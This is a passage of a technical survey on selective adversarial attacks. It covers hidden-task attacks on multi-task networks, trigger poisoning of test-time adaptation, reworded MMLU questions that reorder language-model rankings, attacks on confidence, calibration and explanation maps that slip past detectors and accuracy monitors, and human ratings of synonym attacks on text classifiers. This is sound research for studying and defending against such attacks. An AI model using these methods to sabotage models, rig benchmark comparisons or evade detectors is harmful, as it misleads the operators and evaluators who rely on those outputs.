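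Until someone does this, we can't use the Cityscapes results to measure how much the condition weakens an attack under an ℓ∞ budget. They still show that selective damage is possible, because the constrained attack achieved it regardless of how poorly the ordinary attack performed.

### Each image or only the average

Average scores can't show whether the constraint held for every image, and the search doesn't guarantee it. Tuning the manual weights against a dataset score would constrain only the average, and the automatic version has no final step that rejects an image if another task got worse.

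In a run that targeted segmentation with IFGSM, a close relative of PGD, the average disparity error rose from 81.51 to 81.85, so the error must have risen on at least one image. In most other runs the average stayed the same or improved.

To settle the question, an evaluator would record each task's loss on every image before and after the attack and report the joint success rate. For tasks such as segmentation, the evaluator would also need to set how large a drop in an image's score counts as a failure, since almost any change to the image alters the predicted labels of a few pixels.

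### Attacking a task the attacker cannot see

Guo and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the target task. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* removes that access. The paper describes an entrance system that openly recognises faces and secretly estimates each visitor's gender and age. The attacker knows the shared part of the network, perhaps because it is a public pretrained model, and has labelled data for the visible tasks. The attacker does not have the part of the network that performs the hidden task, or any labels for that task.

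The attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose abilities that further training leaves out.

1. Copy the shared network B and train the copy further on the visible tasks only. The result, B′, loses some of the information that the hidden task needs.
2. For an image x, calculate the change in the internal features, Δ = B′(x) − B(x).
3. Search for a small change to the image that moves the original network's features to B(x) + βΔ. A β above 1 exaggerates the forgetting.
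4. Add a penalty, with weight γ, for errors on the visible tasks.

The attacker can't measure success on the hidden task, so they have to tune β and γ on the visible tasks. The rule was to choose the strongest setting at which no visible task lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

The main test used photographs of celebrities with five yes-or-no tasks and a budget of 8/255. With gender as the hidden task, accuracy on it fell from 97.66% to 37.44%, while accuracy on the four visible tasks averaged 99.76%. That average implies that all four visible tasks were right on at least 99.04% of the images. The joint success rate was therefore between 61.6% and 62.6%, a strong result for an attacker who never saw the target task's output.

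The penalty mattered most on a dataset of clothing photographs. When garment type was the hidden task, an attack with β = 10 and no penalty cut hidden accuracy from 81.83% to 16.00% but left visible accuracy at 36.16%. With β = 20 and the penalty, hidden accuracy was 18.88% and visible accuracy was 93.15%.

Performance on the visible tasks was probably better here than it would be on new photographs. On clean images, the four visible tasks in the gender experiment averaged about 88.6%, so the attack apparently improved them by 11 points. The paper attributes such gains to the attacker's extra training data. But the attacker used the same tenth of the dataset to train B′ and to create the altered images, so B′ had already been trained on the correct visible labels for those images. The penalty also uses these labels. An attacker with a new, unlabelled photograph would have neither advantage.

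### Why overall accuracy can miss the failure

A selective attack may change an overall score very little. In the hidden-task results, average accuracy across all five tasks was 90.4% on clean images and 87.3% under the attack on gender. A monitor that tracked only this average would record a fall of 3 points, although accuracy on gender fell by 60. If the attack affected one image in a hundred, the average would fall by about 0.03 points.

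Tracking accuracy on each task separately would reveal a sustained attack, but the operator needs correct labels for every task, including those nobody normally checks. A single altered image could still go unnoticed. A consistency check like that of Chen and colleagues doesn't need labels. Preserving the other task can make an attack easier for such a check to detect, because the two outputs then disagree. In the Cityscapes network, for example, a check might flag an image if part segmentation finds wheels where segmentation finds no vehicle. Gender and hair colour have no such fixed relation, so a similar check wouldn't protect the face network.

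### Keeping predictions on other inputs the same

In the attacks described so far, the side condition concerns other outputs for the altered input. It can also concern other people's inputs if they affect the same model. An example is test-time adaptation, in which a classifier keeps updating itself on incoming unlabelled images to cope with changes such as fog or camera noise. Images from several users may arrive in one batch, and each can influence the predictions for the others.

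*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) considers an attacker who submits altered images to a test-time adaptation system. The attacker wants the classifier to give a chosen label to other users' images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, while predictions on images without the trigger look normal. The attacker may change each pixel of the submitted images by up to 16/255 but can't see or alter the other users' images.

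The search has one loss for the triggered images and another for changes in the predictions on untriggered ones. Their gradients a and c pointed in conflicting directions on 99.9% of steps. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore give priority to the attack. At each step they choose the direction d that makes the smaller of a·d and c·d as large as possible, subject to

‖d − a‖ ≤ γ‖a‖, with γ below 1.

The distance on the left gives more weight to movement from a towards c when the gradients conflict, which keeps d closer to a. The distance between d and a is always less than the length of a, so a small enough step against d always lowers the attack loss, before clipping to the budget. There is no such guarantee for the other loss.

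The results below average five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as blur and noise. The last two columns measure how far predictions on untriggered images moved from normal. One compares the spread of the classifier's uncertainty, and the other compares how stable its answers are when the images are slightly transformed.

| Search | Attack success | Shift in uncertainty | Shift in stability |
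|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 87.43% | 0.245 | 20.12 |
| Both losses added | 37.65% | 0.078 | 5.81 |
| Attack given priority | 91.03% | 0.225 | 20.19 |

Adding the losses kept predictions much closer to normal but made most attacks fail. Giving priority to the attack restored its success, but on these two measures it disturbed other predictions about as much as ignoring the side condition. However, it kept the frequencies of the classifier's labels close to normal, while the attack-only search made the target label conspicuously common.

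All of these measures can stay close to normal even if the predictions for individual untriggered images change. For example, if an attack changed 50 predictions from "cat" to "dog" and 50 from "dog" to "cat", the label frequencies would stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can keep some summary statistics close to normal, but it doesn't show that other users are unaffected. An evaluator could check whether they are by running the adaptation with and without the attack and counting the untriggered images whose predicted labels differ.

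As on Cityscapes, the method had a higher success rate than the attack-only search. Here, though, this could happen even with an exact search, because the attacker optimises on a local copy of the original model with the attacker's own images, while the reported rate is measured on other images and a model that has since adapted. A search that fits the local copy less closely may work better on those images and that model.

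### Changing the ranking of language models

Selective attacks can also distort comparisons between models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to make one language model answer questions wrongly while the reference models still chose the correct option. They edited questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and could change the instructions and the question but not the answer options.

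The clearest results compare two sizes of the same model on 285 questions. Before the attack, Qwen2-7B scored 74% and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 58%. After word substitutions aimed at the larger model, the larger model scored 58% and the smaller one 62%, so a 16-point lead became a 4-point deficit. In the Llama 3.2 family, the 11-billion-parameter model fell from 69% to 59%, just below the 3-billion-parameter model at 60%, a difference of only about three questions.

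Typing errors had less effect than word substitutions. In the same two-model test, typing errors aimed at Qwen2-7B lowered its score only to 68%, and it stayed ahead of the other model.

The three-way comparison of Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B is harder to interpret. When Mistral was the target, substitutions cut its score from 59% to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. But several other scores come from college chemistry questions alone, and Dubrovsky and colleagues subtract them from baselines for all subjects. Those differences reflect both the effect of the attack and the difficulty of chemistry, so they aren't evidence of selectivity.

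Dubrovsky and colleagues also had a language model reword whole questions and trained it on the rewordings that worked best. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 71%, while the other two models' scores changed by only a few points. Raising a chosen model's score was less selective, since Qwen2.5-7B reached 86% but Llama's score fell by 16 points.

The reference models' correct answers are some evidence that an edited question still has the same answer, but the models may have memorized the original question and its answer in training. All the models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current leading models is unknown.

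Someone who can choose the wording of a benchmark after seeing the models' answers could therefore favour one model without making the questions look harder for the rest. A fairer comparison would fix several wordings of each question before testing any model, and report how much the ranking changes from one wording to another. If two models swap places when the wording changes, the benchmark doesn't support a firm claim that either is better.

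## Experiments on labels, confidence and explanations from one model

A classifier usually returns a confidence along with its label, and some systems also display an explanation. An attacker can corrupt one of these outputs and leave another unchanged. When the attacker targets the confidence, the label is the auxiliary output, and the side condition is that the label must not change.

### Reversing the order of confidence

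The simplest confidence score is the probability the network assigns to its chosen label. In selective prediction, a system answers only when this score is high enough and defers the other cases, for example to a human expert. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Deferring lowers this risk only if mistakes tend to have low confidence.

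Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs labels five photographs, four of them correctly. An attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the four correct labels and raises its confidence in the wrong one. With two classes, no label changes as long as the classifier's confidence in that label stays above 50%.

| Photograph | Label | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 95% | 55% |
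| B | correct | 90% | 60% |
| C | correct | 80% | 65% |
| D | correct | 70% | 68% |
| E | wrong | 60% | 95% |

Accuracy is 80% before and after the attack. If the system defers its two least certain cases, it defers D and E before the attack and gets the other three right. After the attack, it defers A and B, which it had right, and keeps its only mistake. A system that answers only when confidence is above 75% does even worse, going from three correct answers to one wrong answer.

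The average selective risk measures the quality of such an ordering by averaging the error rates for the most confident case, the top two, the top three and so on. In the example it rises from 4% to 46%.

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) carried out this attack on networks trained on ImageNet.

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label, and keep only the sign of each component.
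2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises it.
3. If the label is still the same, stop. Otherwise halve ε and try again from the original image, up to 15 times.
4. If every attempt changes the label, return the original image.

The check in step 3 strictly enforces the side condition on every image, so accuracy stays exactly the same. Step 2 requires the true label, which a real attacker may not have, although another accurate model could supply a good guess.

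The white-box results for a ResNet-50 network with 76.01% accuracy are below. The budgets are ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| No attack | 7.0% |
| 0.00005 | 8.6% |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% |
| 0.005 | 55.5% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the average selective risk would equal the overall error rate, 24.0%. The risk was already higher than that at a budget of 0.0005, so the confidence scores were worse than random numbers. The worst possible ordering ranks every mistake ahead of every correct answer and gives an average selective risk of about e + e·ln(1/e) for an error rate e, or 58.2% here. The largest attack came close to this value.

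These budgets are small because the attack doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary. A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, and 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step. An 8-bit image file stores only whole steps, so saving the image would erase the smaller change. An attacker could use that change only by feeding unrounded pixel values directly to the network.

In the black-box version, the attacker computes gradients on ten other ResNet-50 networks and obtains only labels from the target. At a budget of 0.05, average selective risk rose to 45.7% for ResNet-50. For EfficientNetB0, a different architecture, it rose from 6.9% to 30.1%. In the white-box setting, averaging the outputs of ten networks reduced the risk to 13.4% at a budget of 0.0005, half that of a single network, but the risk was 51.1% at 0.005.

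Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which learns during training which cases to reject. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, had a selective risk of 0.12% at 64.8% coverage. Under attack at a budget of 0.005, the risk at the same coverage was 7.96%. The network mislabelled 5.17% of all images, so its selective risk at that coverage could be at most 7.98%. Under attack, it therefore accepted nearly all the images it mislabelled.

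The search was crude, and a larger budget sometimes did less damage. When the confidence score came from the variation between several randomised runs of MobileNetV2, one attack produced an average selective risk of 62.4% at a budget of 0.005 but only 44.5% at 0.05. The attack therefore missed a better solution at the larger budget, probably because it takes a single step. A search with many small steps could do more damage.

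### Breaking calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|.

Calibration and ranking are different properties. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to defer.

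In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks on calibration that must leave the predicted label unchanged. The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up. The overconfidence attack maximises the probability of the predicted label. The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones. The fourth attack aims for a random confidence on each image.

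The table gives black-box results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 55.8% |

The maximum miscalibration attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image. The overconfidence attack did less harm because the network was usually right. It even reduced calibration error, from 6.4% to 4.3%, on a vision transformer whose average confidence was below its accuracy.

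In theory, maximum miscalibration can produce an error of 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For this network, that is 99.1%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of search steps, but their stopping rule also contributes. The search ends once the top two probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, which can happen when both are near 50%. To reach the theoretical limit, the attacker would have to lower the confidence in correct labels to 1%.

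Accuracy would not reveal these attacks, but an operator would see them in average confidence, which can be tracked without true labels and fell from 92% to about 50% in three of the four. The selective-prediction attack has a similar weakness, because a system with a fixed threshold would suddenly defer far more cases. Avoiding such a check would require a further side condition on the overall distribution of confidence, which neither group of researchers imposed.

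Existing detectors of adversarial examples were less reliable against these attacks, though not in every case. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense separated clean images from ordinary black-box attacks with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC for maximum miscalibration was 0.72. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, it still had an AUC of 0.99 against the white-box version.

Most repairs also failed. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, left a calibration error of 64.3% after the attack. Training on calibration attacks left 50.4%, and ordinary adversarial training left 43.1% but reduced accuracy to 79.0%. Compression scaling, which maps low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range, left the lowest error, 21.8%. It helps because an accurate classifier should usually be confident. But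 if the scores stay in the same order, the system still defers the wrong cases.

### Bounds on the worst case

For some classifiers, one can bound the damage from an attack without running it. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) starts from classifiers built with randomized smoothing. For each image, smoothing guarantees that no change within a given ℓ2 distance alters the label or moves the confidence below a lower limit l or above an upper limit u.

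This gives a simple bound on the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The worst case has every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

(1/n) × [sum of (1 − l)² over correct predictions + sum of u² over wrong ones].

Expected calibration error is harder to bound, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose one correct prediction's confidence can fall to 0.50 and one wrong prediction's confidence can rise to 0.50. At those limits the Brier score is at its worst, 0.25, but the calibration error is zero, because both predictions fall in the same bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 50%. If the wrong prediction's confidence is 0.49 instead, and a new bin starts at 0.50, the calibration error is 49.5%.

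Emde and colleagues therefore include the assignment of predictions to bins in the optimization problem, which they write as a mixed-integer program and solve approximately. Their solver found larger errors than the two simpler methods they compared it with. It can still miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a guaranteed upper limit like the Brier bound.

They then fine-tuned smoothed classifiers on attacks against calibration. On CIFAR-10, among models with similar certified accuracy, the estimated worst-case calibration error at a distance of 1.0 fell from 56.36% to 47.08%, which still allows severe miscalibration. At a distance of 0.05 it fell only from 10.90% to 9.97%, and on ImageNet the gains were 1% to 2%.

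### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

Ordinary adversarial training aims to keep labels correct, and researchers disagree about how far it also protects confidence. Emde and colleagues ran four attacks that preserve the label while raising or lowering the probability of either the true class or the predicted class. The table shows the calibration error under the most damaging of the four, calculated using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

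| Benchmark and budget | Training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | standard | 3.06% | 18.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | adversarial | 20.69% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | standard | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | adversarial | 9.03% | 13.54% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the attack's effect on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the standard network was under attack, so its stability would not help an operator who needs accurate probabilities.

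Galil and El-Yaniv found that AdvProp, a training method that uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images, gave little protection. At a budget of 0.0005, it cut the average selective risk under attack from 29.2% to 14.5%, but at 0.005 the AdvProp network reached 57.0%, slightly worse than the standard network's 55.3%. AdvProp was not designed for robustness, so these results are weak evidence about networks trained to be robust.

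Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training does protect uncertainty estimates, without any special defence. Their theory covers two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's output. With unlimited data, standard training leads the network to output z. Adversarial training leads it to output

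z − β(2z − 1).

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the output is 0.74. Adversarial training thus makes the network less confident, so an attacker must raise its confidence further to make it overconfident. For underconfidence, the proposed explanation is that uncertainty peaks at the decision boundary and robust training stops many images from reaching it.

The argument about underconfidence is weak. A label is robust if its probability stays above 50% for every perturbation within the budget, so 51% is enough. Ledda and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes is 0.6931 at 50% and 0.6929 at 51%. An attacker could therefore make a network almost completely uncertain while every label stays correct.

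Their experiments cover 23 adversarially trained models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. For each image, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy within the budget and took the difference. They did not require the label to stay the same, so their attacker had more freedom than those above. Leaving out one model with unreliable gradients, the average difference on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, while the maximum possible entropy for ten classes is 2.30. The attacks therefore had a limited effect on average, although the comparison includes no undefended models.

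But robust accuracy was a poor predictor of an individual model's result. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable difference had a robust accuracy of only 52.48%, while the one with the largest had 63.89%.

That second model did especially badly when Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from classes it had never seen. Without an attack, an unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a familiar one 84% of the time. After an attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, this fell to 35%, so the model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar image. For another model, with 66.10% robust accuracy, the figure fell only from 83% to 68%. Adversarial training often helps, but the robustness of a model's confidence has to be tested separately.

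### A wrong label with the old explanation

Other attacks do the reverse, making the label wrong while keeping another output unchanged. Many explanation methods, or interpreters, produce a map showing which parts of an image mattered most to the classifier's answer. An ordinary attack often changes this map visibly, so a person looking at it might notice that something is wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack called ADV² to prevent this. It looks for an image x within the budget that minimises

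(loss for a chosen wrong class) + λ · ‖g(x) − m‖²,

where g(x) is the interpreter's map for the altered image and m is the map the attacker wants, usually the one for the original image. This is a weighted sum, with the risk of perturbation waste that comes with it. They attacked four interpreters.

- GRAD rates each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the probability of the class.
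- CAM combines the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their contribution to the class.
- RTS trains a second network to predict the map directly.
- MASK searches, for each image, for a small region whose replacement by noise most reduces the probability of the class.

Plain gradient steps failed against some of these explanation methods. GRAD's map is itself a gradient, and in piecewise linear networks the gradient of that gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of the linear pieces. MASK's map comes from a search, so the attack alternates between updating the image and updating an estimate of the map. Starting with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack also made the search for adversarial images more efficient.

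The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, each with a random wrong class as the target. The last two columns show the average change per pixel in the map on ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Interpreter | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, DenseNet-169 | Map change, ordinary PGD | Map change, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
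| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates count only wrong labels, so they aren't joint success rates. Zhang and colleagues consider a map plausible if its overlap with the original map is above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, but they report only average overlaps. For MASK on ResNet-50 the average was 0.65, which is possible even if almost 70% of the maps fell below 0.5, as long as the rest matched perfectly. For RTS the average was 0.93, so at most about 14% could have fallen below 0.5. The attack on RTS therefore produced both a wrong label and a plausible map for the great majority of images, but the joint rate for MASK is uncertain.

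The attacker can also choose a completely different map, so the label and the explanation are evidently separate enough for an attacker to control both. When the target map was a patch of random shape and position, ADV² produced the chosen wrong label on 99% to 100% of images, and the resulting maps were much closer to the patch than to the original map.

One theoretical result implies that, for some interpreters, a large change in the classifier's output must also change the map, though the change can be too small to see. These interpreters guarantee that the importance values add up to the change in output relative to a reference image. If the original image is the reference, the total change in the map must be as large as the change in output. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a total change of 1, spread evenly, comes to less than 0.00001 per value.

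Zhang and colleagues also added a third requirement, that the altered image evade feature squeezing. This detector compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image, for example by blurring. With one type of blurring, it detected 98.6% of the basic attacks on MASK but only 16.5% of the attacks designed to evade it. The average overlap of the maps fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.61. Other settings of the detector still detected up to about half of the evasive attacks on MASK.

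The first of the two defences they considered is to show maps from several interpreters, since an attack on one interpreter seldom preserved another's map. For example, an attack on GRAD changed the CAM map by 0.24, about as much as ordinary PGD did. They did not test this defence, and an attacker could include all the interpreters in the attack's objective.

The second defence trains the interpreter on ADV² images so that its maps for altered and original images differ as much as possible. In a test on RTS, ADV² could no longer reproduce the original map, and maps for clean images hardly changed. This is promising, but the test covers only one interpreter and one kind of attack. The defence is also difficult to use, because a person who sees only the altered image has no original map to compare with the one they are given.

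### A missing label that the measures overlook

Some classifiers give an image several labels and return the k with the highest scores. Evaluators often measure these classifiers by precision at k, the share of the k returned labels that are correct. An attack that removes every correct label from the top k would reduce this measure to zero. In *When Measures are Unreliable*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that removes only chosen labels and moves other correct labels into the top k to replace them.

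Suppose a photograph shows a cat, a table and a chair, and the system returns two labels.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Precision at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | cat | table | chair | lamp | 100% |
| After | table | chair | lamp | cat | 100% |

The system no longer reports the cat, but its precision is still 100%. If it returned three labels, precision would fall to 67%, because only two other correct labels are available. The attack can therefore avoid lowering precision only if there are enough other correct labels to replace the missing one, or if the system was already returning a mistake that one of them can replace.

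The attack minimises the sum of three terms:

- a penalty on the size of the change,
- the amount by which the highest-scoring chosen label exceeds the label in position k + 1, or zero if it doesn't,
- the amount by which the label in position k exceeds the lowest-scoring of the other correct labels, or zero if it doesn't.

The gradient of a single ranked score involves very few labels, so Sun and colleagues replace the last two terms with averages over several ranks. The resulting objective, which they describe as convex, is convex in the network's scores but not in the pixels the attacker changes, because the network is not linear. The search can therefore still get stuck in a poor local solution.

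They report that the attack kept both the images and the standard measures close to normal on three large benchmarks, PASCAL VOC, MS COCO and NUS-WIDE. An evaluator who has the true labels could still find the damage by measuring how often the system returns each label when it should. For cats, that share would drop towards zero.

### Fixed concept predictions

Some networks predict a class and also concepts, such as whether a traffic sign is red or has eight sides. A concept-based property attack must make the class wrong while keeping chosen concept predictions unchanged. For example, it might change the predicted class from "stop" to "speed limit" while the network still predicts that the sign is red and has eight sides.

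Let A be the set of altered images within the budget that the network misclassifies, and C the set of images on which the required concept predictions hold. An ordinary attack may return any image in A, but a concept-based attack must return one that is also in C. Adding a side condition like this never enlarges the set of valid results. Retraining on concept-based examples does not guarantee robustness to ordinary attacks, because the network may still misclassify the images in A that are outside C.

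If the network computes its class only from its concept scores, an attacker who must keep all those scores exactly the same cannot change the class. The class may still change if only the yes-or-no answers must stay the same, because the scores behind them can move. A rule that red, eight-sided signs are stop signs would catch the attack in the example, but an attacker who knew the rule could change the concept predictions to match the wrong class.

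The reasoning about A also applies to ADV², because both attacks need the classifier to predict a wrong class. A classifier that gave the right label to every image within the budget would withstand both. Its confidence could still be badly wrong, because the attacks on confidence use images that are still labelled correctly. An attacker could also distort its explanations without changing the label. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence or explanations are robust. Some labels could also be vulnerable to attack even if the precision score stays steady.

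## Human ratings of attacks on text classifiers

An attack on a text classifier exposes an error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Replacing a single word can change the correct label. In one review from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which made the correct label positive instead of negative. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, found that few of the attacks it covered accounted for this possibility.

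Most attacks use a sentence encoder as a proxy for this condition. The encoder E turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and aims to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The attack accepts an altered text x′ only if

cos(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. Many attacks also apply a test of this kind to each replaced word.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change the correct answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. More often, an edit changes the meaning but not the correct answer, as when a positive review calls a film "moving" instead of "funny".

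### Rating two synonym attacks

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. TextFooler replaces words one by one, starting with those most important to the classifier. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones.

For each attack method and dataset, ten paid online workers rated each of 100 successful attacks. They saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

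LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In another test, workers saw single sentences from film reviews and guessed whether a computer had altered them. They were right 69.2% of the time, but they judged 43% of TextFooler's sentences to be unaltered.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its conditions. Based on further ratings, they raised the minimum similarity for each pair of words from 0.5 to 0.90 and set the minimum for the whole text at 0.98. They also used LanguageTool to reject replacements that introduced grammar errors. They attacked BERT, a widely used language model, trained separately for each dataset.

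| Dataset | Rating, original | Rating, adjusted | Success, original | Success, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

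The threshold for words lowered the attack's success rate more than the threshold for whole texts did. Depending on the dataset, the adjusted attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts without the threshold for words, and on 23% to 45% without the one for whole texts.

### Looser conditions or a better search

TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's had, but GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75, so TextFooler had more replacements to choose from. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same conditions on 1,000 MR sentences.

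| Conditions | Search | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Adjusted | TextFooler | 10.6% | 27 |
| Adjusted | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search did slightly better under both sets of conditions but needed far more queries. The choice of conditions changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while the choice of search changed it by at most 4. These results cover only one dataset and one classifier, and the gap between the searches under the adjusted conditions is only 14 sentences. Still, TextFooler's reported lead evidently came from its looser conditions. When any new attack changes both its search and its side conditions, its reported improvement may likewise come from the conditions.

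### Changed meanings and changed labels

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed workers single word replacements, each with a few words of context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") on a seven-point scale, compared with 3% for BAE, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap. Words that fit the same gap can have opposite meanings, as "dull" and "funny" do in a film review.

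They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. They estimated the chance that an attack changing i words is valid as pⁱ, where p is the share of replacements that are valid. With p = 0.24, the chance is 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

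The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes at once. But valid replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. If all texts had the same number of replacements, and the replacements in each text were either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

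A larger problem is that a replacement can change the meaning without changing the correct label. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Some reviews were original and others had been altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. They therefore mislabelled about 28% of the altered texts, but would probably have mislabelled about 11% without any attack.

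People correctly labelled only 55.4% of BAE's texts, which is close to guessing, but 85.9% of TextFooler's, which is not significantly different from their accuracy on the original texts. Yet TextFooler's texts averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. Many of them evidently differ in meaning from the originals but have the same correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer on them is wrong. The 96% of TextFooler's attacks that Hauser and colleagues call invalid must include many such errors.

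*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found that its attack mostly preserved the labels. People's accuracy on the altered IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals.

Replacing words without changing the label is hard for people too, because the words that influence a classifier often influence readers as well. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. They succeeded about half the time, but other readers found that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their sentiment.

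High rejection rates don't always mean that texts were invalid. For most attacks, *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from attacked texts, discarded more than 85% of the successful examples. It dropped around 60% to 80% of examples because they failed to fool other models, which doesn't show whether they kept their meaning.

### Attacks that fool the similarity model

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI in which the first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side." The attack changed the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The target model's answer changed from "follows" to "contradicts", which is correct for the new sentence. The attack still counted as a success because the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), the most common similarity model in such attacks, gave the two versions of the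 second sentence a similarity of 0.93.

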